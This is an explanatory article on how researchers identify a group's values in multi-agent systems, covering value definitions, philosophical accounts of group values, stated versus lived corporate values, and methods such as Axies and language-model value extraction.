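# Identifying a group's values in multi-agent systems: which values, how they relate and how much each one counts

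## What is the problem of identifying a group's values?

Identifying a group's values means working out which ideas of what is desirable guide the people or programs in it, how those ideas relate, what they require in practice and how much each one counts. In a multi-agent system, several people or programs act in a shared setting. Computer scientists who study these systems treat identifying values as a separate research problem, because a program needs some description of a community's values before it can act in line with them. People face the same problem whenever they start a job or join a club.

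One example is uHelp, an app that members of a community use to ask one another for everyday help, such as fetching a child from school or standing in at work (Osman, Rosell and colleagues, *uHelp*, 2023). A member picks a type of task, fills in the details and sets two limits: how much trust a helper must have earned, and how far the request may travel through the member's network, whether to friends only or to friends of friends and beyond. The app passes the request along within those limits. The member then picks one of the people who volunteer and rates the help afterwards.

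The team designed the app with single parents in Barcelona, eighteen of whom came to a first meeting. The parents saw it as an improvement on WhatsApp, where they had to either choose the recipients of each request by hand or send it to some people they thought unsuitable. Osman and d'Inverno report in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024) that fairness also came up in the design meetings. The parents did not want greedy members who kept asking for help and never offered any.

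In the version of the app that Osman and colleagues describe, anyone can ask for help at any time, and members rate those who help but not those who ask. A newcomer could make six requests in her first two weeks, get no warning from the app, and lose the goodwill of people whose help she will need in the third. The app doesn't display the community's idea of fairness, so she has to learn that fairness matters there, what counts as fair, and how much it matters compared with other things. The month-long trial of the app also doesn't show how far the parents acted on that idea. The team tracked such things as registered users and completed or expired requests, and mainly learned that the app needed a more intuitive design.

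### Values, norms and value systems

In this literature, an agent is a person or program that chooses its own actions, and a multi-agent system is several agents acting in a shared setting. Examples include the uHelp community, a hospital team, and a factory where robots and people work side by side.

The word "value" gives more trouble. Osman and d’Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, set out ten definitions from the social sciences which do not agree even on what sort of thing a value is: a conception, a belief, a principle or a conviction. What the definitions share is easier to state. The psychologists Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, worked with five features that recur across the literature:

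1. A value is a concept or belief.
2. It concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving.
3. It reaches beyond any particular situation.
4. People use it to choose and to judge actions, other people and events.
5. It ranks higher or lower than other values.

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) uses the features to classify security and independence as values, but not thirst or a liking for blue ties. Thirst is a bodily need that a drink satisfies, and a liking for blue ties concerns one kind of object and sets no standard for anything else. Fairness among uHelp members is a value because it applies to lifts, loans and babysitting, members judge one another by it, and it can matter more or less than privacy. The list of features is distilled from other people's definitions, though, and is not based on an experiment. The data in the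 1987 paper, ratings by 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany, concern which kinds of value people tell apart instead.

The first feature is the disputed one. Kurt Lewin, whose definition is among the ten, held that people don't try to reach fairness as they would a goal; it guides their behaviour as they pursue other things. By 1994 Schwartz was defining values as goals. Osman and d'Inverno don't take a side, and the choice seems to matter little for identifying values, since a newcomer needs to know how to act fairly whether fairness is a goal or a guide.

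Schwartz (2022) has since lengthened the list to six, adding that trade-offs among competing values guide what people do. He also remarks that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an action would serve one value at the expense of another. If he is right, a newcomer who simply asks the members what they value may not hear about values that no conflict has yet brought to mind.

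Norms are narrower than values. A norm is a rule or shared expectation about what agents in a group must, may or must not do, and it usually concerns specific actions. uHelp's code contains many norms. For example, a volunteer may back out and volunteer again as often as he likes until the deadline for volunteering. A newcomer could learn every such rule and still not know what the rules are for. The purpose of this one might be to respect volunteers' time, or only to attract more offers, and the difference matters when a case comes up that the rule does not cover.

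A value system is a set of values together with their relative importance. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) points out that some researchers give each value a numerical weight, while others only rank the values. Either way, two groups can share the same values but differ in how important each one is to them. Three doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona told Osman and d'Inverno that, at their hospital at least, justice came first among the four standard principles of medical ethics, followed by avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and doing good. A hospital that put autonomy first might well treat some patients differently.

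### The problem and its two cases

Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, named this the "value identification and categorisation problem". The task is to establish what the values are in an existing or imagined multi-agent system, how they relate to one another and how important they are. The problem arises when someone wants to join an organisation and do well in it, and so needs to understand its values and how they relate to her own. It also arises when someone designing a new system wants to work out with all its stakeholders which values it should uphold.

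These cases differ in what would make an answer correct. The person joining uHelp is trying to learn values that the community already has. She can be wrong about them, and can find out that she was from how the members behave and how they react to her. When the parents held the first design meeting, there was no uHelp community yet whose values they could be right or wrong about. They brought values from their own lives but also had some deciding to do, and a good answer was largely one they could agree to. A newcomer therefore relies mostly on evidence about conduct, while a designer relies mostly on agreement. The cases still overlap, because later members have to discover what the designers settled on.

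An agent can understand a group's values without sharing them. Osman and d'Inverno allow that an agent may recognise its community's value system and still decide not to act on it, or may leave if that system clashes badly enough with its own. Some organisations, however, want their members' values to move closer to theirs. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes work with fire departments, which have clear values that often differ from place to place. New firefighters usually arrive with their own value systems, and Osman suggests that training in simulations could bring those systems closer to the department's.

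A full answer to the problem has four parts: a list of the group's values, how they relate to each other, what they mean in practice and how important each one is. Osman and d'Inverno complain that existing methods mostly produce only the list. Programs that extract values from written text, for example, typically produce only headings such as "fairness".

A newcomer to uHelp who knew only that fairness matters would not know whether she could ask for help on her first day. Among the parents there, fairness meant that no member should ask for significantly more help than he or she had volunteered. Osman and d'Inverno also give a version that a computer can check, in which a member's requests may not exceed 125 per cent of the number of times that member has given help. Someone who has helped eight times may then ask ten times, but a new member who has helped nobody may not ask at all. The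 parents' looser wording arguably allows a first request. In a second community, of volunteers who support older people, fairness meant something else.

How values relate to one another is a separate question from how much each one counts. Reciprocity, for example, is a more specific form of fairness, and Osman and d'Inverno propose to record such links in a graph that runs from general values down to checkable conditions. The relative importance of values matters when they conflict. Suppose a member has used up his allowance of requests, but he cannot get away from work and needs someone to collect his daughter in half an hour. Whether the others would think it wrong of him to ask depends on how they rank fairness against the care of a child, which can't be worked out from the list of values or the definition of fairness.

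### Neighbouring problems and rival divisions

Identification is the first of four challenges in the 2023 roadmap. The second is aggregation and agreement, which means getting from individual members' values to the group's. The third is value-aware decision-making, where an agent that knows its own value system and the group's has to decide what to do. The fourth is to build an ethical multi-agent system, whose makers can demonstrate over time that it is aligned with human values, even as its users' values change.

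Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the problem differently, into three steps that they call value inference. Researchers first identify which values are relevant to a context, then estimate how each stakeholder prioritises them, and then aggregate the individual priorities into a consensus for the society. They infer values from behaviour, which includes both what people do and the reasons they give. They think questionnaires too often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers.

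In one example, an online consultation about COVID-19 rules, the estimated value system of one participant, Amber, differs noticeably from that of the society. Amber may simply disagree with most people, but the difference could also come from an error. The list of values may omit something she cares about, or the program may have misread her behaviour. If she denies that she differs from the society at all, the aggregation may be wrong. The researchers would have to revisit a different step for each of these errors, which seems the best argument for keeping the steps separate.

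Identification here yields only a list of values, so it is a smaller task than it was for Osman and d'Inverno. Estimation then determines how important each value is to each individual, and aggregation combines these results for the group. This process suits a policy maker who has many contributions on a platform better than it suits someone in her first week, who can hardly estimate every colleague's value system and has to form a view of the group more or less directly. The three steps also don't establish what each value means in practice. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that value inference does not cover value learning, which means working out, from examples or from interaction with people, how well a decision accords with a value. One could complete all three steps for uHelp and know that fairness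 ranks second, but still be unable to say whether a tenth request is fair.

A year after their first roadmap, Osman and d'Inverno moved towards the narrower usage by renaming the first challenge "value identification and representation" and splitting it into two stages. Identification means establishing which values are relevant to an individual or collective in a given context. Representation covers the relations between those values, their relative importance and the conditions that give each value its practical meaning. The problem is much the same as before, but the new name makes it clearer that listing values does not solve it.

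Osman has since made the problem part of a larger aim, "value awareness". A value-aware AI system identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. Identifying and understanding values is the first of these three pillars, and the other two depend on it because a program cannot follow or cite values it has not identified. Osman also places aggregation under this first pillar, whereas the earlier roadmap treated it as a separate challenge. VALE 2026, the fourth in a yearly series of workshops on engineering values into AI, likewise listed value learning and aggregation as a single topic.

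The border between identifying a group's values and aggregating its members' values keeps moving because it depends on what it means for a group to have values. If a group's values are just the result of combining its members' values, identifying them requires aggregation. But if the group has values in some other way, a newcomer may be able to find them without learning what each member thinks.

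## In what sense can a group have values?

A group's values could mean an average of what its members value, the values in its leaders' speeches and official statements, whatever the norms in force promote, or whatever the group rewards. These may well coincide in a small club, but they can differ in a larger organisation, and then anyone identifying the group's values has to decide which to look for.

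### One group, four answers

Suppose five people work at an electricity company's telephone help desk, and each has divided 100 points among four values. Kindness to callers gets 37 points on average, speed 27, honesty 23 and privacy 13. But the company puts honesty first on its website. The desk's rules mostly protect privacy. For instance, staff must check a caller's identity twice and may discuss an account only with its holder. The desk also rewards speed by giving a monthly bonus to whoever closes the most calls.

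Suppose a newcomer takes a call from an elderly man who can't make sense of his bill. His daughter is sitting beside him and understands it better than he does. The newcomer notices that the company has been overcharging him. If kindness comes first, the newcomer should stay on the line for as long as he needs. If honesty comes first, she should mention the overcharge even though he hasn't asked about it. If privacy comes first, she should refuse to talk to the daughter, and if speed comes first, she should end the call within a few minutes.

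If the newcomer wants to do well at the desk, she mostly needs to know what it rewards, so that she can predict how others will respond to what she does. The bonus is only one of those responses. Her colleagues may stop helping her if she cuts callers off, and her manager may dismiss her if she breaks the privacy rules, so she also has reason to learn the members' values and the norms.

A designer setting up a new help desk needs to know what the future staff and callers value, so that she can write norms and bonus schemes that promote those values. A regulator who wants to know how the company treats its callers would look at the norms and rewards, which probably affect the staff's conduct more than the website does. He also needs the website, because he may be able to hold the company to what it has told the public.

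In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza attribute values to a system's rules as well as to its participants. Their example is a city's policy on water use. The city might aim to reduce average consumption per person by regulating sanitation standards in new housing or subsidising water-saving devices in older homes. Sustainability is then a value of the policy, even if some households do not care about it. Noriega and Plaza therefore propose assessing how well a policy serves its own values separately from how acceptable it is to each stakeholder.

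But rules do not always promote what their makers intended. If the help desk's double identity check mostly makes confused callers hang up, someone who infers the desk's values from the rule's purpose will get a different answer from someone who infers them from its effects.

The official answer may seem natural for a group of programs, because developers choose the programs' instructions. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a survey of over 200 publications on systems of agents built on large language models. They work from the top down, from the perspective of developers and regulators, starting with universal values, then those of nations and industries, then those of particular organisations. They leave out the values of individuals. Yet they allow that values can arise from how agents interact. For example, agents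 that divide up roles and tasks may settle into a decentralised structure, and so embody a resistance to monopolies of power. If that is right, reading the developers' list would not be enough to identify the values of a group of programs either.

### One party's view of another's values

Osman and d'Inverno check their model against a review of research on values by the psychologist Rohan, who distinguishes three kinds of value system. A personal value system consists of a person's own priorities. A social value system also belongs to one person, and consists of what she believes another person's or group's priorities are. A cultural value system contains the values that a group "endorses or promotes".

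Osman and d'Inverno's matching notation uses $V_x$ for the values that x holds and $V_{x>y}$ for what x believes y's values to be, where x and y can each be an individual or a group. If n is the newcomer and d the help desk, $V_n$ is her own values, $V_d$ is the desk's and $V_{n>d}$ is her present view of the desk's. To identify the desk's values, she has to bring $V_{n>d}$ closer to $V_d$, which she can do without changing $V_n$. The notation also covers $V_{d>n}$, the desk's view of the newcomer's values, which Rohan does not discuss. Osman and d'Inverno leave the question of how a group forms such a view to later research.

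Rohan reports that theorists disagree about what $V_d$ refers to. Some understand a group's values as the average of its members' personal priorities. Others understand them as what the leaders or other significant members believe the group's priorities should be. At the help desk, the average gives kindness, while the leaders' view gives honesty, if the website reflects that view. Rohan's own definition doesn't settle the matter, since a group can endorse one thing and promote another, as the company does by endorsing honesty while its bonus scheme promotes speed.

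Osman and d'Inverno use $V_d$ to describe the group as a whole, and individual members need not share it. They argue that norms have to determine who decides its contents, as they do in human societies, and that the right arrangement varies. A company might fix an assistive robot's values in advance, a hospital might leave the decision to an elected board of medical staff, and the users of uHelp could all vote. This seems a sensible way to decide who has the authority to set a group's official values. It is less useful for finding out which values the group acts on, because the help desk could hold a fair vote, adopt kindness as its chief value and still pay bonuses for speed.

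### The sum of its members, or something more?

The disagreement that Rohan reports rests on an older one in philosophy, over whether a group can have attitudes of its own. Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that it cannot, except as a manner of speaking. He held that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most industrial workers are. On this view, a group's values would be a summary of its members' values, and a good survey of the members would be enough to find them.

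Even if such a survey is right about each person, it could still mislead a newcomer about how they behave together. Each person at the help desk might value kindness but believe that the others care only about speed. Kindness would then come out on top in the survey, but nobody would expect it of a colleague or defend it in a meeting.

Margaret Gilbert puts more weight on what members can expect of one another. Her account centres on joint commitments, which people make together rather than individually. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), she uses this idea to explain why people who do something together have obligations to one another, and why each needs the others' agreement to leave early. In an earlier essay, *Joint Commitment*, she says that joint commitment is probably also at the core of the everyday notion of collective valuing.

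On Gilbert's account, the single parents who first used uHelp value fairness as a group if they have jointly committed themselves to it, even if one of them privately thinks it overrated. Suppose this parent keeps asking for help and never gives any. If there is a joint commitment, she has let the others down and they are entitled to complain, whereas if the group's values are only a summary of its members' values, she just has unusual priorities. Such complaints are therefore, on this account, better evidence of the group's values than the parents' private opinions.

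The account fits the parents, who met and talked about fairness, better than it fits the electricity company. The company's staff may never have committed themselves, jointly or otherwise, to the value of honesty stated on its website. Someone in another department may have written that statement before any of them arrived. It's also unclear when a newcomer becomes party to a commitment others made. One might object, too, that some groups form because their members already share a value, in which case the commitment can't be what makes the value theirs.

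Christian List and Philip Pettit go further than Gilbert's idea of commitment and argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Their argument draws on a puzzle about voting, which Pettit sets out in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* with an example from the law. Three judges have to decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial relied on inadmissible evidence, or if someone forced the appellant to confess. The judges vote as follows:

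| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the majority rejects both possible grounds for a retrial and still favours a retrial. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and Pettit calls the more general problem the discursive dilemma. If the court votes on the conclusion, it grants a retrial even though no ground for it has majority support. If it votes on the grounds, it refuses a retrial that two of the three judges think the law requires. If there were three possible grounds and each judge accepted a different one, a court voting on the grounds would refuse a retrial that all three judges support.

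A court has to give reasons for its decisions and stick to them, so it can't follow the majority on every question. As Moen summarises the argument, such a group has to form a set of judgments that few or perhaps none of its members hold. List and Pettit conclude that these judgments belong to the group itself, and that its members' attitudes alone can't fully explain what it does.

The same could happen with values. Three parents who run uHelp might have to bar any member who has been either unfair to other members or careless with a child. If they vote on each reason separately, like the judges, they could keep a member whom two of them would bar. A newcomer who asked all three for their opinion of this member would then predict the wrong outcome, unless she also knew how the group decides.

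The argument has at least one weakness, because voters can anticipate the result. If judge A wants a retrial and knows that the court will vote on the grounds, he can vote that the confession was forced even though he doesn't believe it. He and judge B then form a majority on that ground, and the court grants the retrial. An observer who treated the court as a single agent would conclude that it believes the confession was forced, when only one of its judges does. To understand what happened, the observer has to look at what each judge wanted.

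*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the dilemma, based on how much force a court's reasoning has as precedent. Sometimes a majority of judges supports a rationale while only a minority supports the premises stated for it. If both had equal force in later cases, this would suggest that the court had a mind of its own. The researchers found no such discontinuity between the court's attitudes and those of its members. This counts against List and Pettit's theory in a setting that should suit it, since few groups take as much care as courts to give reasons. A hospital board or a company may still work differently.

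The dispute matters for identifying values mainly because it changes what one should examine. If Quinton is right, one should ask the members. If Gilbert is right, one should find out what members think they may demand of each other. If List and Pettit are right, one should examine how the group reaches and justifies its decisions.

### Stated and lived values

The easiest way for a newcomer to identify a group's values is to read its website, but this would mislead her to some extent, and none of these philosophers would do it. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein (2010) analyses an organisation's culture at three levels. Artifacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as the building, people's clothes and the ceremonies. Espoused beliefs and values are the ones that members give when they explain what they do. Basic assumptions are beliefs so familiar that members no longer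 debate them, and members regard anyone who doesn't hold them as foreign or crazy. Schein counts a published list of values among the artifacts, which he thinks are easy to observe but very difficult to decipher.

Espoused values may match the assumptions that guide people's work, but they may also be rationalisations or hopes for the future. Schein thinks American organisations commonly espouse teamwork while rewarding individual competitiveness. Hewlett-Packard's official philosophy, "The HP Way", favoured teamwork and management by consensus, but engineers in the computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

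Schein thinks a leader's beliefs and values can become the group's assumptions, but only after the group has acted on them with some success. Suppose sales fall at a young company and a manager proposes more advertising. At first her colleagues regard this as her personal belief. If they try it and sales recover, and this happens a few more times, they come to take it for granted that advertising works and tend to forget that anyone doubted it. Moral values are harder to test this way, and Schein thinks they spread when members reinforce them in one another and feel comfortable living by them.

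To look beyond the single case of Hewlett-Packard, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, examined the websites of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, in 2011. They sorted the advertised values into nine categories, and the average company advertised four. Innovation appeared on 80 per cent of the websites, and integrity and respect on 70 per cent each. Most of the performance measures they tested, including return on sales, the frequency of class-action lawsuits and Tobin's q (the ratio of a firm's market value to the replacement cost of its assets), showed no correlation with the advertised values. The exception was customer satisfaction, which was higher at firms that advertised integrity.

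A firm could be entirely honest and earn no more for it, so a lack of correlation with profit doesn't show that the companies ignored their values. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales reported a more relevant finding in an earlier draft. The values that firms advertised were uncorrelated with those that their employees shared, and even with those of their managers.

To measure the values that people experienced at work, Guiso and colleagues used surveys that the Great Place to Work Institute conducted at 679 American companies between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated from 1 to 5 how true it was that "Management's actions match its words" and that management was honest and ethical in business. Among the 385 publicly traded companies, those with higher ratings tended to have a higher Tobin's q. A one standard deviation increase in the first rating was associated with an increase of 0.19 or 0.47 standard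 deviations in Tobin's q.

The two figures come from two attempts to correct for a halo effect. Employees who are happy with their pay may rate their company higher on everything, including integrity, so the economists controlled for answers to a statement that should have little to do with integrity. Controlling for "This is a physically safe place to work" gave the lower figure, and controlling for "I can be myself around here" gave the higher one. For the number of applicants per job, the choice of statement even reversed the direction of the correlation. The link between integrity and Tobin's q held up under both controls, but its size is uncertain.

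The link also does not show that integrity makes companies more valuable. Managers may find it easier to keep their word when business is good, or capable managers might be responsible for both the integrity and the higher value. The companies had also applied for a place on a list of the best employers, so they were not typical. Guiso and colleagues acknowledge that only a field experiment could convincingly show that integrity improves performance.

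MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* compares stated values with employees' experience more directly. The researchers collected the official values of more than 500 large organisations and 1.2 million employee reviews from the website Glassdoor. They gave each value on a company's list equal weight, so innovation counted for 25 per cent at Charles Schwab, which listed four values, and about 5 per cent at Quicken Loans, which listed nineteen. They then used the reviews to calculate how often employees who mentioned a value spoke of it positively. If half of those who discussed integrity praised the company for it, the company scored 50 per cent.

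The researchers ranked each company's emphasis on nine common values against that of others in its industry, then made this comparison for each value. All nine correlations were very weak, and those for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity were negative. A newcomer who knows that a company stresses collaboration more than its competitors do can therefore infer almost nothing about whether its employees will praise it for collaboration.

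The companies may have been sincere. A firm might stress collaboration because its departments don't cooperate, and its efforts might be working, though from a low starting point. Employees might also judge a company more harshly on a value it advertises. A comparison at one point in time can't distinguish these possibilities from empty talk. Following the same companies before and after they change their official values would help.

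The reviews are also an imperfect record of lived values, because they show how well employees think a company does on a value, not how much that value counts there. Staff at a hospital that puts safety first may complain about safety more than staff elsewhere, because they notice more lapses. Neither the website study nor the review study recorded what the companies rewarded, so they can't confirm Schein's observation that firms espouse teamwork and reward competition. To check that, a researcher would need to know who got bonuses and promotions, and what for.

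## How can the values that matter to a group be found?

Someone who wants to list a group's values can start from values researchers have already named and check which of them matter in this group, or she can name the values herself from what the members say and write. A ready-made list makes groups easy to compare, but a list built from the members' own words tends to fit the group better and can contain values no researcher thought of.

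### Ready-made lists

Schwartz's list of basic values has been especially influential. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, trace it to a questionnaire with 56 items that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries answered. It contains ten values, which Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, define briefly as follows:

| Value | What it concerns |
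|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success through competence |
| Power | Status and control |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Conformity | Restraint under social norms |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

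A later version has 19 values and separates, for example, personal security from the security of society. Moral foundations theory, a rival account from psychology, has five pairs of a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Some professions have their own lists, such as the four principles of medical ethics that the doctors at Hospital del Mar ranked.

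If two hospitals both rank the four principles, different wording can't explain a difference between their rankings. A list also serves as a checklist, so an investigator using Schwartz's list will ask about tradition even if nobody at the electricity company's help desk mentions it. Decades of refinement have also made the wording fairly clear to ordinary readers.

The main objection is that such lists are too general to guide a decision. *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, gives the example of a town planning its switch to green energy. The planners could ask residents whether security matters more to them than self-direction, but asking whether preserving the landscape matters more than energy independence would probably be easier to answer and more useful. The same word can also mean different things in different settings. Privacy can mean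 being left alone, but on social media it mostly means controlling what happens to one's information. The uHelp parents' idea of fairness is not one of Schwartz's ten values, and the closest, probably universalism, doesn't include giving in return.

In later work on value inference, Liscio and colleagues add that experts drew up the general lists without the active participation of the people concerned. Nurses on a ward might care most about honesty between colleagues, which none of the four medical principles covers, and a researcher who offered them only those four would miss it.

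### Asking people, and reading what they write

Designers who want a list of values that fits the setting often turn to value-sensitive design, a set of methods for building technology around the values of the people it will affect. It has a general list too, but its practitioners also interview people, walk them through scenarios, or show them photographs and videos of situations in which they might use the technology. The uHelp design meetings took a broadly similar approach.

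In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a participatory study of AI use in research, participants named scientific integrity and the reliability of research, which are specific to their work, and sustainability, respect and human care, which they wanted to uphold everywhere. So a group's list may well need both specific and general values.

Talking to people lets researchers ask them what they mean. But these methods usually involve few participants, because someone has to moderate each session. Most people also find it hard to think about values without a concrete prompt.

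Written text offers a way to reach more people. In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues compared questionnaires with free writing among 767 people recruited online. Values drawn from the writing predicted everyday behaviour better than the questionnaire scores did. This supports using people's own words, though the study looked at individuals rather than groups.

Wilson, Shen and Mihalcea organised value words with the help of online workers in *Building and Validating Hierarchical Lexicons with a Case Study on Personal Values* (2018). A program grouped seed words for values by similarity of meaning. The workers then rearranged the groups into a tree, so that a researcher could count mentions of a broad value or of a narrower one below it. The tree drew on many people's judgments instead of one theorist's, but it was still meant as a general list rather than one for a particular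 group.

One can also combine the approaches. *Thematic Analysis of Words that Invoke Values in the Net Neutrality Debate* (Fleischmann, Takayama and colleagues, 2015) does this with testimony about whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Annotators first coded the testimony with values from an existing inventory, and the researchers later reread it with no fixed categories. This order also seems sensible for a newcomer, because the inventory keeps her from overlooking common values and the open reading can add values the inventory lacks.

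### Axies: a list from a group's opinions

Axies, a method proposed by Liscio and colleagues, is the most carefully tested way to build a list of values for one setting. A few people read opinions and name the values behind them, while a program chooses which opinions they read next.

Finding a group's values starts with a collection of opinions about one topic. The researchers used two consultations in the Netherlands from spring 2020, in which citizens chose among policy options and could give reasons. One, on lifting COVID-19 measures, yielded 59,461 opinions. The other, on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, yielded 3,221. One participant who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that loneliness was a bigger killer than the virus. A reader can infer from this reason that mental health matters to the participant, without the participant naming it as a value.

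Nobody can read 59,461 opinions in an afternoon, so the program has to pick. It first turns every opinion $o$ into a vector $M(o)$, a list of 768 numbers, using a language model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. When an annotator writes down a value $v$ with a name $n_v$ and a set of keywords $K_v$, the program gives that value a vector too. It adds up the vectors of the name and keywords and scales the result to length one:

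$$M(v)=\frac{M(n_v)+\sum_{k\in K_v}M(k)}{\lVert M(n_v)+\sum_{k\in K_v}M(k)\rVert}$$

Let $S$ contain every opinion that anyone in the group of annotators has already seen, plus every value that this annotator has written down. For each unread opinion, the program finds the distance to the nearest member of $S$:

$$d_o=\min_{x\in S}\ \text{distance}\big(M(o),M(x)\big)$$

It then shows the annotator the opinion with the largest $d_o$, the one least like anything already in $S$. Suppose she has just read about loneliness and written down "mental health". An opinion about isolated grandparents might lie 0.2 from the nearest item in $S$ and one about bankrupt restaurants 0.7, so the program would show her the one about restaurants next.

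Each annotator works alone at this stage. After each opinion she can add a value or change the name or keywords of an existing one, and the program suggests related words. She stops when new opinions no longer change her list. In the tests, this took a little over an hour on average and produced 11 values for COVID-19 and 13 for energy.

The annotators then meet to merge their lists. The program shows them the two most similar values first, since those are the most likely to be duplicates. Whoever wrote each value explains it, and the group decides whether to merge the two, reword them or leave them as they are. This took just under two hours per list. Finally, the annotators check each value against Schwartz's features of values. They skip the requirement that a value reach beyond particular situations, because Axies looks for values specific to a situation. Some of the results therefore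 don't meet Schwartz's definition of a value, which would matter to a psychologist but makes little difference in planning.

Every entry in the finished list has a name, some keywords and a defining goal, which states what someone who holds the value wants. The entry for mental health has the keywords "loneliness", "quality of life" and "stress", and its goal is to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being. Such an entry gives more detail than a name alone, but it is still far from a condition that a computer could check.

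Because the program seeks out unusual opinions, its list can include a value that one citizen expressed alongside one that ten thousand expressed. The list covers the range of values in the collection but does not show how much each one counts.

### How well Axies worked

Six researchers (four graduate students and two postdocs) split into two groups of three, and each group applied Axies to both topics, producing four lists of nine to fourteen values. For COVID-19, one group's list included well-being, fairness, care and nuclear family, while the other's included mental health, equality, belonging to a group and acceptance of misbehaviour.

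Two policy experts rated how useful it would be for a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about each COVID-19 value, each energy value and each of Schwartz's ten values, without knowing which list a value came from. Both were graduate students with a background in technology and policy, so calling them experts is generous. They rated the COVID-19 values much more useful than Schwartz's for decisions on COVID-19, and the same was true of the energy values for decisions on energy. One exception was "control", from a COVID-19 list, which scored below the midpoint for COVID-19 and above it for energy.

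To compare the two groups' lists, 72 online workers labelled 100 opinions from each topic. Each worker used only one list, and each opinion received labels from three workers per list. The researchers counted a value as present in an opinion if at least two of the three had chosen it. For each pair of values, one from each list, they then took the opinions with at least one of the two values and calculated the share that had both. Every value overlapped at least partly with a value in the other group's list. For example, "economic prosperity" matched "economic security", and "planning for rainy days" matched "technical reliability".

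Liscio and colleagues conclude that the results do not depend on who applies the method, which seems too strong. A single shared opinion is enough for some overlap, and they did not test this question statistically. All six annotators were also highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35, so the experiment can't show that annotators of other ages or backgrounds would have written similar lists.

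When labelling opinions, workers found more values per opinion with the Axies lists than with Schwartz's values, and they agreed more often on which ones were there. The energy lists being longer may partly explain why workers found more values, but it wouldn't explain the better agreement. Agreement was still low with every list. Workers also found the energy values less clear overall than Schwartz's, and they were puzzled by "distrust", whose defining goal was that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf.

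The experiments also leave open how much the program contributes, because nobody compared Axies with three people reading opinions in random order.

A more serious limit is that Axies involves stakeholders "only passively", as Liscio and colleagues concede in their work on value inference. The Dutch participants supplied the opinions but had no say in what the values were called or whether the list was right. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 review, argues that stakeholders should take an active part rather than serve only as sources of data. Taking a draft list back to some of the participants and asking what is missing would require fairly little effort. It could catch a mistake such as reading "acceptance of misbehaviour" into a comment that its author meant as a complaint.

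### Language models as readers

In Axies, a language model only chose what people would read. Earlier programs could label texts with values automatically, but only with values from a fixed list and only after training on labelled examples. Large language models can work from a plain-language description of the task instead. *EAVIT* (2025) combines the two approaches. A small trained model picks likely values from a fixed list, and a large model makes the final choice among them, which keeps the large model's instructions short and lowers costs.

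Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did not use a fixed list of values in *Values in the Wild*. They studied which values Claude, the AI assistant made by their employer, Anthropic, expresses in ordinary use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and had a model discard those that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. The model would discard a request for the capital of France, for example, but keep a question about whether to change careers.

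Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each one and named the values in it, using one to four words for each. It was instructed to infer the assistant's values from its choices as well as its statements, but to record only the values the user stated outright, to respect his privacy. If a user complains about his job and the assistant suggests that he reshape his role, the model might record "personal agency" for the assistant. If a user says he wants a reunion to strengthen family bonds, the model records "family bonds" for him, but if he asks about a cheap campground, it does not record "economic inclusivity".

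The result was 3,307 different values for the assistant and 2,483 for the users. The model found at least one assistant value in almost every conversation, but a user value in fewer than half. This difference is weak evidence about people, because the instructions alone would have produced much of it.

The researchers organised only the assistant's values. A program turned the 3,307 labels into vectors and grouped similar ones. A language model then named the groups and assigned each label to one of them. Repeating the process gave 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. The researchers checked every group and rewrote names that were unclear or wrong. Practical values, such as efficiency and professional standards, made up 31 per cent of all instances.

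Every value on Schwartz's list seemed to have a counterpart among the 3,307, but the reverse did not hold, since few lists made for humans include anything like "logical coherence". This is good evidence for keeping the approach open, because someone looking for Schwartz's ten values would have missed much of what was distinctive about the assistant.

The five headings deserve less weight than the labels beneath them, because the researchers chose the number five in advance. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) regrouped the same 266 clusters with another method and a different model, again with a preset number, and got four categories: attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity. These only partly match the original five, though both taxonomies have a category for doing tasks well and one for avoiding harm. Since both numbers were preset, neither shows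 how many kinds of value there are.

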